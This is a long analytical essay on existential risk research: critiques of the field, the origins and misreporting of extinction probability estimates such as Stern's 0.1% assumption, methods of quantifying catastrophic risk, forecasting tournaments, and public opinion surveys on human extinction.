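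A famine caused by a volcanic eruption shows the difference this makes. Suppose dust and sulphur from an eruption dim the sun and cut every country's grain harvest by 10% for a year. (All figures here are invented, and the example ignores stored grain.) A researcher who looks only at the hazard would estimate how often such eruptions happen, how much they cool the planet and how much grain is lost. The researcher would find that 90% of the usual food remains, conclude that the year would be bad but wouldn't threaten humanity, and move on to larger eruptions.

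In a simple model, the world is divided into exporters and importers. In a normal year the exporters grow 80 units of grain, eat 60 and sell 20. The importers grow 20 and buy those 20, so they eat 40. After the eruption the exporters grow 72. If they still eat 60, they have only 12 to sell. The importers then have those 12 plus 18 of their own, or 30, which is 25% less than usual. If the exporters' governments panic and ban exports, the importers have only 18, a loss of 55%. The same eruption can therefore reduce the importers' food by 10%, 25% or 55%, depending on what other people do.

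In Liu and colleagues' terms, the eruption is the hazard, the dim and cold growing season is the exposure, and the importers' dependence on trade that a foreign government can stop is a vulnerability. Under Avin's scheme, the food system fails, the damage spreads first through the air and then through trade, and governments fail to coordinate. Nobody can prevent the eruption, but countries could store grain or agree in advance to keep exports open. Grain stores would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, which could block sunlight in the same way. A researcher who studied each hazard separately might not notice that grain stores help with all three.

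Cremer and Kemp criticised Ord for concentrating on volcanic supereruptions. They argued that a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it set off failures in vulnerable infrastructure.

The vulnerability account has weaknesses too. Geologists can estimate how often volcanoes erupt, but nobody can say with much confidence whether a particular government will ban exports in a future crisis. Almost any shock can look like a potential catastrophe if the analyst assumes a fragile enough society, so the approach needs some way to rule scenarios out. Losing 55% of the grain in some countries would cause a terrible famine but not extinction, so a longtermist could accept the whole analysis and continue to work on AI.

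Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that attention to different kinds of risk need not be zero-sum, because a healthy field can study both sudden and slow disasters. This is less true of hiring than of ideas, since a centre with one open post has to choose which kind of risk to hire for.

Some people in the effective altruism movement later accepted the criticism. On the movement's forum, Nathaniel Cooke explained Kuhlemann's distinction and wrote that effective altruists and forecasters thought about risk along "idiosyncratic and limited lines", overlooking what disaster researchers and safety engineers already knew. However, Arnscheidt et al. (2025) observed that researchers still often study pandemics, nuclear war and AI in isolation.

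### Pinker's objection

Unlike these critics, who wanted the field to worry about more things, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thought people already worried about too many. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he used statistics on health, wealth and violence to argue that life had improved enormously, and he included a chapter on existential threats. He regarded nuclear war and climate change as serious problems that people could solve. He mainly criticized the habit of adding speculative disasters to the list of threats and then treating doom as likely.

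Pinker thought that forecasts of catastrophe were poorly grounded. Experts had predicted that chaos would follow when computers' clocks reached the year 2000, but very little happened. He found the fear of AI confused, because a machine that destroyed humanity by following an instruction too literally would have to be brilliant enough to take over the world yet too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

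He also argued that false alarms do harm. American fear of a Soviet lead in missiles had fed the nuclear arms race, and fear of weapons of mass destruction had helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He added that people who hear that humanity is doomed for a dozen reasons may conclude that trying to prevent disaster is pointless.

The replies to the first part of this argument are fairly strong. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, following Bostrom, wrote that our past survival is no longer a reason to expect that we will keep surviving, because our technology has no precedent. A list of failed predictions is also weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct one. On AI, the usual answer is that a machine could understand its makers' wishes perfectly and still have no reason to follow them.

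Pinker had expected engineers to make AI safe as they had made other machines safe. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a culture of safety consists of people who point out what could go wrong and then find ways to prevent it. In 2018, Torres published a long critique of one part of the chapter, accusing Pinker of quoting sources out of context. The accusation concerns Pinker's scholarship, so his warning about false alarms could still be right even if the accusation is true.

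In 2017, Pinker bet money against Rees's prediction that an act of bioterrorism or a laboratory accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. COVID-19 killed more than a million people before that deadline. Who was right depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory, so even a prediction with a date and a number can fail to settle an argument about risk.

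The claim about fatalism is harder to assess because it concerns how readers react, which takes experiments to measure. The field's writers did take it seriously. Towards the end of *The Precipice*, Ord told readers not to exaggerate the risks, be fanatical or despair.

### Cremer and Kemp's charges

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp shared Pinker's fear of overreaction but little of his confidence in progress. They wrote as insiders, since in 2021 Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

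Cremer and Kemp's main charge was that few people hold these values, although the field claims to protect everyone. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humans lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without any major new technology, just as it would be if they died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would find it strange to put the two in the same category.

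Cremer and Kemp's evidence was suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. But philosophers' views may differ from the public's, and people can agree with an association without joining it. Cremer and Kemp admitted that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanism if asked.

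Cremer and Kemp also argued that Ord's plan for the future was circular. Ord wanted humanity first to reduce existential risk to a very low level and then to spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. But he defined an existential risk as a threat to that potential, so Cremer and Kemp asked how anyone could identify the threats before deciding what they threatened. The problem does not arise for extinction, as they partly conceded, because an asteroid that killed everybody would rule out almost every future anyone might want. But the problem remains for cases such as a permanent return to life without farming, which Ord counted as a catastrophe and some people might not.

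They therefore proposed separating the science from the ethics, with some researchers studying how catastrophes and extinction might happen and others studying why extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are worth preserving. A transhumanist and a critic of transhumanism could then work on the same estimate of volcanic risk. But the separation can't be complete, because somebody still has to decide which risks to study first.

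The most serious charge was that attempts to prevent extinction could themselves be dangerous. In 2019 Bostrom considered a world in which a future invention let almost anyone destroy a city. One safeguard he described was a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear so that officials could intervene in time. Cremer and Kemp feared that an aspiring dictator might find this useful, and pointed out that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. Defenders can read it as a thought experiment about an extreme case. Cremer and Kemp had in mind the precedent of the United States, which let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack because of the threat of sudden nuclear war.

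Cremer and Kemp asked why the field so rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies altogether. Governments had done something similar before. After the United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of such techniques, and research on them seems to have dwindled. Cremer and Kemp suspected that researchers dismissed bans on AI partly because they wanted the future that AI might bring. That criticism fitted much of the literature in 2021, but it fits less well now that Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest transhumanists, has called for an international agreement to stop work on superhuman AI.

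Cremer and Kemp wanted to make the field more democratic, with citizens' assemblies considering its policy proposals and a much wider range of people doing the research. They cited work by Hong and Page, who argued that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a uniform group of better individual problem-solvers. That argument applies to questions with a correct answer, such as how often a volcano erupts, but it doesn't show which future is worth a given risk. A longtermist can also object that people who have not been born cannot sit in an assembly. Cremer and Kemp anticipated a different objection, that academics merely explore ideas and have no power. They pointed out that the UN Secretary-General had used the term "existential risks" in a major report and that Boris Johnson had referred to Ord's work while prime minister.

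They criticized what sociologists call an ideal type, a simplified picture that no single person need match. They conceded that many publications supported only some of its parts. A defender could therefore answer several charges by saying that no actual researcher believed all of it. Ord, for instance, also gave reasons for protecting humanity that do not depend on utilitarianism, such as duties between generations.

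Torres was harsher, calling longtermism "the world's most dangerous secular credo" in *Aeon* in 2021. Torres warned that if the future could contain trillions upon trillions of lives, almost any crime today might seem justified by a tiny increase in the chance of reaching it. The philosopher Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian and an inspiration to effective altruists, gave a similar warning. This objection is powerful against anyone who simply maximises expected value, but much weaker against a longtermist who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Cremer and Kemp took a middle position. They did not accuse longtermists of planning atrocities, but noted that Marx had not intended Stalin's dictatorship either.

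### Money and silence

The critics also worried about where the money came from. Cremer and Kemp listed the billionaires and millionaires who had funded the main centres, and noted that some donors also had advisory roles. They observed that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, had published views very close to the techno-utopian approach. The agreement between donors and researchers is real, but a list of grants can't show whether researchers adjusted their views to please donors or donors looked for researchers who already agreed with them.

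Beard and Torres wrote that researchers might have held back criticism for fear that money would go elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp's paper did not accuse anyone of self-censorship. But in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum when they released the paper, they wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that senior scholars had told them privately that criticising leading effective altruists could cost them funding.

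Cremer and Kemp's account is good evidence that people warned them that funders might punish them, because they heard the warnings firsthand and had something to lose by making them public. It is much weaker evidence that any funder would have done so, because the people who warned them may have been mistaken. It also cannot show how common the fear was.

Later events give some reason to doubt that the pressure was severe. Cremer and Kemp thanked almost two dozen people for reviewing drafts, and Open Philanthropy later funded the study that documented how few women and people outside rich countries wrote the field's papers. But the charge is that some criticism was never published, and these published examples cannot rule that out.

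The critics' accounts are not independent of one another either. Beard and Torres thank Kemp for comments on their history, and Cremer and Kemp cite that history for the field's origins. Beard and Kemp worked at the same Cambridge centre. Beard and Hobson (2024) reprinted the history, Cremer and Kemp's critique, Avin's classification and *Governing Boring Apocalypses* as the first four chapters of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. A story that appears in all four is one circle's view of the field, developed in conversation. It may still be right, but the agreement adds little to the evidence.

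To find out how much criticism researchers held back, an interviewer would have to speak to people who abandoned a paper or left, promise them anonymity, and compare their accounts with funders' records of rejected applications.

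## Expert probability estimates and how they reached the public

People who had never heard of longtermism could still come across one of the field's estimates. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reported guesses about various disasters by people at an Oxford conference that July. The median guess for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%.

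In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They asked how good or bad the long-run result would be if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" result such as human extinction. In 2020 Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century.

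| Estimate | Event | Time span | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees: 50% | the end of our present civilisation | to the end of the century | one person's judgement |
| Oxford conference: 19% | human extinction | before 2100 | informal survey, median answer |
| Machine-learning researchers: 5% | an "extremely bad" result, if machines outperform people at everything | none | survey of published researchers, median answer |
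| Ord: 1 in 6, or about 17% | existential catastrophe | the next hundred years | one person's judgement |

The figures in the first column are estimates of different things, so they don't show that Rees was ten times as worried as the machine-learning researchers. A civilisation can end without everybody dying, so somebody could accept Rees's even odds and still put the chance of extinction at 1%. Ord's one in six includes permanent losses short of extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would have to be lower. The machine-learning researchers' 5% assumes that very capable machines will arrive, so anyone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that ever happening would halve it. Their estimate also has no end date.

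The estimates also differ in what they assume about how people will respond to the risks. Ord's estimate of one in six assumes that people will take the risks more seriously as the century goes on. If they carried on as before, he thought the figure would be about one in three.

The conference survey is the weakest of the four as evidence of expert opinion, because people who go to a conference on global catastrophes are likely to be more worried about them than other experts. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers but noted that some might have meant zero, which would have lowered the medians. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The comparison with later estimates also suggests that concerns changed. Participants gave weapons built with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as superintelligent AI. Twelve years later Ord put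 the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and didn't give nanotechnology a figure of its own.

### From a year to a century

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year. To find the chance of surviving a century, multiply the chance of surviving one year by itself a hundred times. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance of survival is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the risk over the century is 9.5%. (Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can't die out twice.)

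The calculation can also be reversed to convert a long-term risk into an annual one. A one-in-six risk over a century is 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% a year. The conference's 19% over roughly 92 years is about 0.23% a year. These conversions are easy to get wrong. The philosopher John Leslie estimated a 30% risk over five centuries, which Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* converted to around 9% a century, but at a constant rate it is just under 7%.

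Nobody has much reason to believe that the rate is constant. Ord didn't believe it, since he thought humanity was passing through an unusually dangerous period. Assuming a constant rate makes little difference over a century but a very large one over longer periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that at 0.1% a year humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years.

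Suppose instead that we think the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% a year. The average is still 0.1%, and the risk over the next century hardly changes, at 9.1%. But the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about one in two, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. A person who says "0.1% a year" could therefore be very pessimistic about the distant future or fairly hopeful.

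### Extinction and car crashes

In spring 2016 several news sites told readers they were more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, a figure in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change.

To assess climate policy, Nicholas Stern and his team had to decide how much weight to give people living far in the future. Economists often count a benefit for less the later it arrives. Stern thought lateness alone was a bad reason to do so, but accepted that future people might not exist to enjoy the benefit. He therefore assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and discounted the future by that amount. At that rate, a benefit to people a century from now counts for about 90% of the same benefit today. At 1.5% a year, for example, it would count for only 22%. Stern's argument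 depended heavily on the 0.1% figure, which he had not derived from a study of wars, asteroids or diseases.

Ten years later it appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation. Four of the five belonged to the Global Priorities Project, a policy group with roots in effective altruism, and the fifth to the Future of Humanity Institute. The main source for what happened next is *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016), an email that the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman wrote to a journalist and later put on his website.

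Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which Sandman considers technically accurate but misleading. They then gave a full page to a two-sentence summary. Its second sentence, which made the comparison with car crashes, began "If this estimate is correct", so within a few lines they had turned a suggestion into an estimate. Elsewhere they made clear that nobody can estimate the annual risk of extinction robustly, but journalists are more likely to use a full-page quotation than a caveat.

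On 29 April, *The Atlantic* published Meyer's (2016) *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, which put the comparison in its subtitle and wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk. By that evening, Harthorne (2016) had rewritten the story for Newser, a news-summary site, as *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*. On 4 May, *Fortune* published Geier's (2016) *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, which presented the 0.1% as something the Stern Review "believe[d]". By then, the coverage had dropped both the word "if" and the purpose of the number.

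A critic on Tumblr then checked the Stern Review and pointed out that the 0.1% was a modelling assumption. The Global Priorities Project accepted the main criticism in an "Errata" post that linked to the critic. The critic and the researchers still disagreed about how deliberate the distortion was. *The Atlantic* changed its text and explained in a note that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note gave the assumption as .01, which is ten times too high.

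In *The end is nigh!*, Cook (2016) told readers of BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, about the correction on 8 May, but also repeated the 9.5% as the chance of extinction in the next century. Faye Flam, the journalist who had written to Sandman, prepared an article on the affair for Bloomberg News, but her editors dropped it on 17 May because it was no longer news.

The correction did not spread as far as the claim. A blog's copy of *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* kept the sentence saying that Stern "estimated" the risk. Wikipedia's article on *Global catastrophic risk* repeated the comparison for a time, and Geier's article was still online without a correction in August 2026. Even people close to the field kept reusing the number. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined it with the 2008 survey and a Vox article to put the risk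 at "~10% or 5-19%", although the post's writer knew that the number was a modelling assumption.

Sandman thought the researchers had done all anyone could reasonably expect to put things right, and that their main point did not depend on the number. Farquhar had compared preparing for a catastrophe to wearing a seat belt, which people do even though any one journey is very likely to be safe. Sandman also knew of an earlier case from 2004, when an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put some assumptions about an influenza pandemic into a computer model and got 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many journalists reported that range as the agency's prediction.

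#### Checking the comparison

The comparison had further problems, even for someone who accepted 0.1%. Meyer used American figures, by which one person in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year. Over a lifetime that is about one in 120, or 0.83%, though Geier gave it as 1.2%. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction during a 79-year life is 7.6%, about nine times the 0.83% risk of dying in a crash. The original "more than five times" was about "a typical person" and may rest on the worldwide road death rate, which is higher than the American one.

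In *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*, the statistician Salil Mehta (2016) raised a different objection to the calculation. He argued that a risk over a hundred years should not be compared with the risks of one lifetime, since an American alive today has on average 43 years left. He was right, and over 43 years a 0.1% annual risk adds up to only 4.2%. He then argued that rare events are less likely in the early years of a period than in the later ones, and cut the annual risk further. This is a mistake, because if an event has the same small chance of happening every year, the risk is no lower in the early years.

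Mehta and Meyer both mentioned that only two events in the past 2,000 years are known to have killed more than a tenth of humanity. These were the plague of Justinian in the sixth century, which killed between 13% and 17%, and the Black Death in the fourteenth. This fact would have supported a more careful comparison, because two events in 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, the same as Stern's figure for extinction, but for global catastrophes.

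Most people survive a catastrophe of that size. If one has a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year and kills between 10% and 17% of humanity, each person's chance of dying in it that year is between 0.01% and 0.017%. An American's annual chance of dying in a car crash is about 0.011%, so the historical record suggests that the two risks are roughly equal. This comparison is uncertain because it relies on only two events. The true rate of such catastrophes could easily be as low as 0.01% a year or as high as 0.36%, and medieval plagues may be a poor guide to a world with antibiotics, air travel and nuclear weapons.

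### Ten ways to get a number

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had meanwhile begun collecting the field's numbers to find out where they came from. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method on a four-point scale from very low to high, using four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence there is, and utility is how much it helps people who must choose or explain a policy. The other two are how well it deals with uncertainty and whether a small research group could use it. Their ratings for the first seven methods were as follows:

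| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | very low | very low | high | very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Existing scientific models, adapted to extreme cases | high | high | very low | high |
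| One person's judgement | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| An average of many experts' judgements | medium | low | medium | low |

The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues were less sure of some than of others, but the methods that are easiest to use are mostly the ones they trusted least.

They did not dismiss the doomsday argument altogether, because it can help set a Bayesian's starting probability, which matters a great deal where evidence is scarce. But people have used versions of the argument to defend very different conclusions, including a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century and a less than 2.5% chance that it will not survive the next 5,100 years.

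#### Models

Simple models look more objective than they are. Two groups of scientists used the same model to estimate the risk that research on making influenza more dangerous would start a pandemic. They multiplied the chance that somebody catches the virus in a laboratory by the chance that it then escapes. Either group's answer would have looked like a scientific result on its own, but the two differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. If one group had said 1 in 1,000, the other would have said less than 1 in 10 billion.

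The historical record can also mislead because it is short. Beard and colleagues imagine that asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing no strike in 100 years of records is 0.996^100, or 67%, so most people who had only those records would underestimate the danger. Near misses help to correct this, because astronomers can use the number of asteroids that passed close by to estimate how often one should hit. Near misses can't fully correct for another bias, which is that the record can't include any event that would have prevented observers from existing.

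A fault tree breaks a disaster into the failures that would have to happen first. In 1995 Russian systems flagged a Norwegian weather rocket as a possible nuclear attack, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear suitcase open before Russia's leaders decided it was a false alarm. A war could start this way only if there were a false alarm and leaders failed to recognise it. If, to use invented figures, a serious false alarm occurred in 10% of years and leaders misread 1% of those alarms, the risk would be 10% × 1%, or 0.1% a year.

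That calculation assumes the two failures are independent, but a political crisis could make both more likely. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year, serious false alarms occur in 55% of crisis years but only 5% of calm ones, and leaders would misread an alarm in 10% of crisis years and never in calm ones. The averages over all years are still 10% and 1%, but the risk of war is now 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1, or 0.55% a year, more than five times the earlier answer. A Bayesian network can include this kind of dependence, which is why Beard and colleagues rated it above the fault tree for rigour. But someone has to supply all the extra probabilities, and nobody had yet used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

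They thought most highly of adapting the large models that scientists already use for climate, epidemics and asteroids. But those models were designed for ordinary conditions, so an extreme result might indicate a real danger or a failure of the model, and usually only the model's builders can tell which.

#### Opinions

Nearly half of the sources in the review (45%) relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues placed Rees's estimate in this group. Four years after the correction, they still included Stern's assumption as an individual opinion about the chance of extinction, although they noted that he had been looking for a discount rate.

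One person's opinion spreads easily because people may accept a number when it comes from someone famous. Beard and colleagues were disappointed that so few of the people who gave estimates had explained their reasoning step by step or stated how unsure they were, since a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reasonably well.

Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if people make them independently. Organisers often hold surveys at conferences, where the participants have just spent days talking to one another. Averages can also behave oddly. Suppose three experts give these answers about superintelligent AI:

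| | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance that it then kills everyone | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Third expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The median expert puts the risk of extinction at 9%. The median answers to the two questions are both 50%, so a journalist who multiplied them would report a 25% risk.

The remaining methods combine opinions in a more structured way. One gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This has improved forecasts in other fields, but nobody can set such questions about human extinction, and skill at predicting next year's computers may not carry over to predictions about the end of the century. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their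 own. Beard and colleagues wanted the field to use Delphi and similar methods much more.

They concluded that no method was best for every purpose. They were more critical of people in the field, who often went on quoting poor estimates when better ones existed. For example, a widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions was higher than most others, and volcanologists often regarded it as pessimistic. Seth Baum of GCRI replied with *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which expanded on their review more than it disputed it.

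### Colours instead of percentages

If the percentages are so unreliable, it may be better not to publish them. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed an alternative based on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worried to be about a particular asteroid.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scale has six colours. Each stands for a range of probabilities over the next century, where an estimate is available, and for a suitable level of effort to prevent the disaster. Users can then move a risk up or down according to its severity and other factors. Turchin and Denkenberger marked asteroids green, and natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow. They marked synthetic biology, nanotechnology, full-scale nuclear war and a large worldwide food shortfall orange, and AI red.

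Ord gave nuclear war about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, while the median guess at the 2008 conference was a 1% chance that it would cause extinction before 2100. A reader who sees both numbers may conclude that the experts know nothing. "Orange" means that the danger is serious, though less so than AI, and that governments should work hard to prevent it, without implying that anyone has measured the risk to the nearest percentage point.

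A reader can't tell from the yellow rating how likely Turchin and Denkenberger thought a nuclear war was, how much they had adjusted for severity, or whether other experts would have chosen the same colour. A full-scale nuclear war and a large food shortage get the same colour, although the war would probably kill far more people directly. Denkenberger, as a founder of ALLFED, also had a professional interest in food shortages. Because the colour combines probability, severity and advice, it is much harder to challenge than a probability such as 5%, which a reader can question by asking where it came from.

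### The persuasion tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, describes the most ambitious attempt to do what Beard and colleagues had asked for, which took place in 2022. Tetlock, a psychologist, was known for identifying "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events a year or so ahead. The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialised in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk generally.

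From June to October the participants forecast the chances of disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They worked first alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams, where each side had to explain its reasons to the other. Finally they read the arguments of another team. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Because the outcomes of long-range forecasts would not be known for decades, they scored some of these by how well participants predicted other forecasters' answers.

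A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

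These estimates can be compared with each other, unlike the earlier ones, because both groups answered the same questions about the same period. The specialists thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, extinction six times as likely, and extinction from AI about eight times as likely. Even the specialists' 6% estimate for extinction is less than a third of the figure from the 2008 conference.

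The participants wrote millions of words to one another over the four months, but the debate hardly narrowed the gap, and most ended with estimates close to their original ones. Karger and colleagues found this puzzling, because two people who respect each other's judgement and share their evidence should come closer to agreement.

Each side could explain why the other might be wrong. Superforecasters could say that people choose to study a danger because they already fear it. Data from the tournament give this some support, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts could answer that superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next few months, when it is usually right to assume that little will change, and that this assumption would mislead them if AI changed the world within a few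 decades.

In 2023 some of the same researchers tried again with AI alone, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the start the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.1%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. By then the two groups understood each other's arguments much better, and they agreed about a good deal of what would happen in the next few years. They differed mainly about the longer run, where the sceptics expected change to be slower and people to adapt.

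Estimates from a larger group of machine-learning researchers had not changed much either. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and again found a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-range questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, found that the specialists and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists about 9%. Participants who did well on the short-range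 questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did badly.

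## Opinion surveys: what the public believed

In her 2018 article for Xconomy, Emilia Javorsky complained that when pollsters asked American adults about the chance of human extinction within 50 years, the answers ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. Yet in a survey of four Western countries five years earlier, about a quarter of people put the chance of human extinction within a century at 50% or more. Going by Javorsky's figures, the public hardly believed in extinction, whereas in the earlier survey many people were more pessimistic than most experts. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers asked the question.

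### Four countries in 2013

In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) reported a survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, carried out in January and February 2013. They recruited a little over 500 people in each country from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and region. Eckersley and Randle (2020) drew on the same survey in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity*, so the answers in that paper also date from 2013.

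Researchers asked people how likely it was "that our existing way of life will end in the next 100 years" and "that humans will be wiped out" in that time. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10, where each number had a verbal label and a probability. For example, 5 meant a "fairly good possibility", or 5 in 10.

On the first question, 54% of people chose 5 or higher, and the average answer was equivalent to a 47% chance. On the second, about extinction, 24% chose 5 or higher, and the average was 25%. Americans were the most likely to choose 5 or higher for extinction, at 30%, compared with 19% in Britain. People born from 1978 onwards were twice as likely to do so as those born before 1946.

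Randle and Eckersley also wanted to know how people respond to the prospect of catastrophe. They distinguished nihilism (losing belief in any social or moral order), fundamentalism (retreating into certainty) and activism (changing one's beliefs in the hope of something better). They wrote a strong and a weak statement of each, and people could agree with as many as they liked:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Everyone | Those who put extinction below 50% | Those who put it at 50% or more |
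|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nihilism: the future is grim, so look after yourself and your loved ones | 48% | 44% | 60% |
| Weak nihilism: enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| Strong fundamentalism: good and evil are in their final conflict | 36% | 29% | 58% |
| Weak fundamentalism: global problems call for a return to traditional religion | 35% | 31% | 47% |
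| Strong activism: people must transform their worldview and way of life | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Weak activism: hope lies in a growing movement for a fairer, more peaceful world | 68% | 69% | 65% |

People who thought extinction was likely agreed much more often with the nihilist and fundamentalist statements, but not with the activist ones. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes alarm will lead to action. However, a single survey can't show whether the expectation of extinction came before or after the other beliefs. Someone who already believes in a final battle between good and evil, for example, has a reason to expect the end of humanity soon.

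People also agreed with the statements rather easily. Since 78% accepted the strong activist statement and 48% the strong nihilist one, at least a quarter of the sample accepted both. Only 13 of the 2,073 people disagreed with all six.

Randle and Eckersley thought the answers probably expressed a general fear about the future rather than considered assessments of particular dangers. Their correlations give this some support. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, belief in extinction correlated at 0.26 with worry about global issues and at 0.23 with worry about personal ones, such as friendships, retirement and the cost of living. If people had based their answers mainly on evidence about wars or diseases, the correlation with personal worries should have been much weaker.

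### One in ten million

The very low figures come from Spencer Greenberg, a social science researcher who surveyed Americans in about 2017. The fullest account of his results cited here is an endnote to 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*. He surveyed users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They tended to be aged 20 to 40 and better educated than average, so they did not represent all Americans.

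In his first survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million. He repeated the survey three times and got higher medians, up to 1 in 100. In each of the four surveys, more than 30% of respondents put the chance below 1 in 10 million. Even in the survey with the highest median, 39% put it below 1 in 10,000.

A median can easily move this much when opinion is divided. Suppose 51% of people think extinction is practically impossible and 49% think the chance is at least 1 in 100. The median is then tiny, but if only two in every hundred people switch from the first view to the second, it rises to at least 1 in 100. The finding that a large group considered extinction practically impossible is therefore more reliable than any of the medians.

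80,000 Hours mostly used the lowest median in its main text. It told readers that Toby Ord's estimates were "about one million times higher than what people normally think". Ord's estimate of one in six, which is not for extinction alone, is more than a million times 1 in 10 million. But Greenberg's highest median, 1 in 100 over 50 years, is equivalent to about 2% over a century, and Ord's estimate is only about eight times that. The endnote acknowledged that such surveys "tend to give very unstable results".

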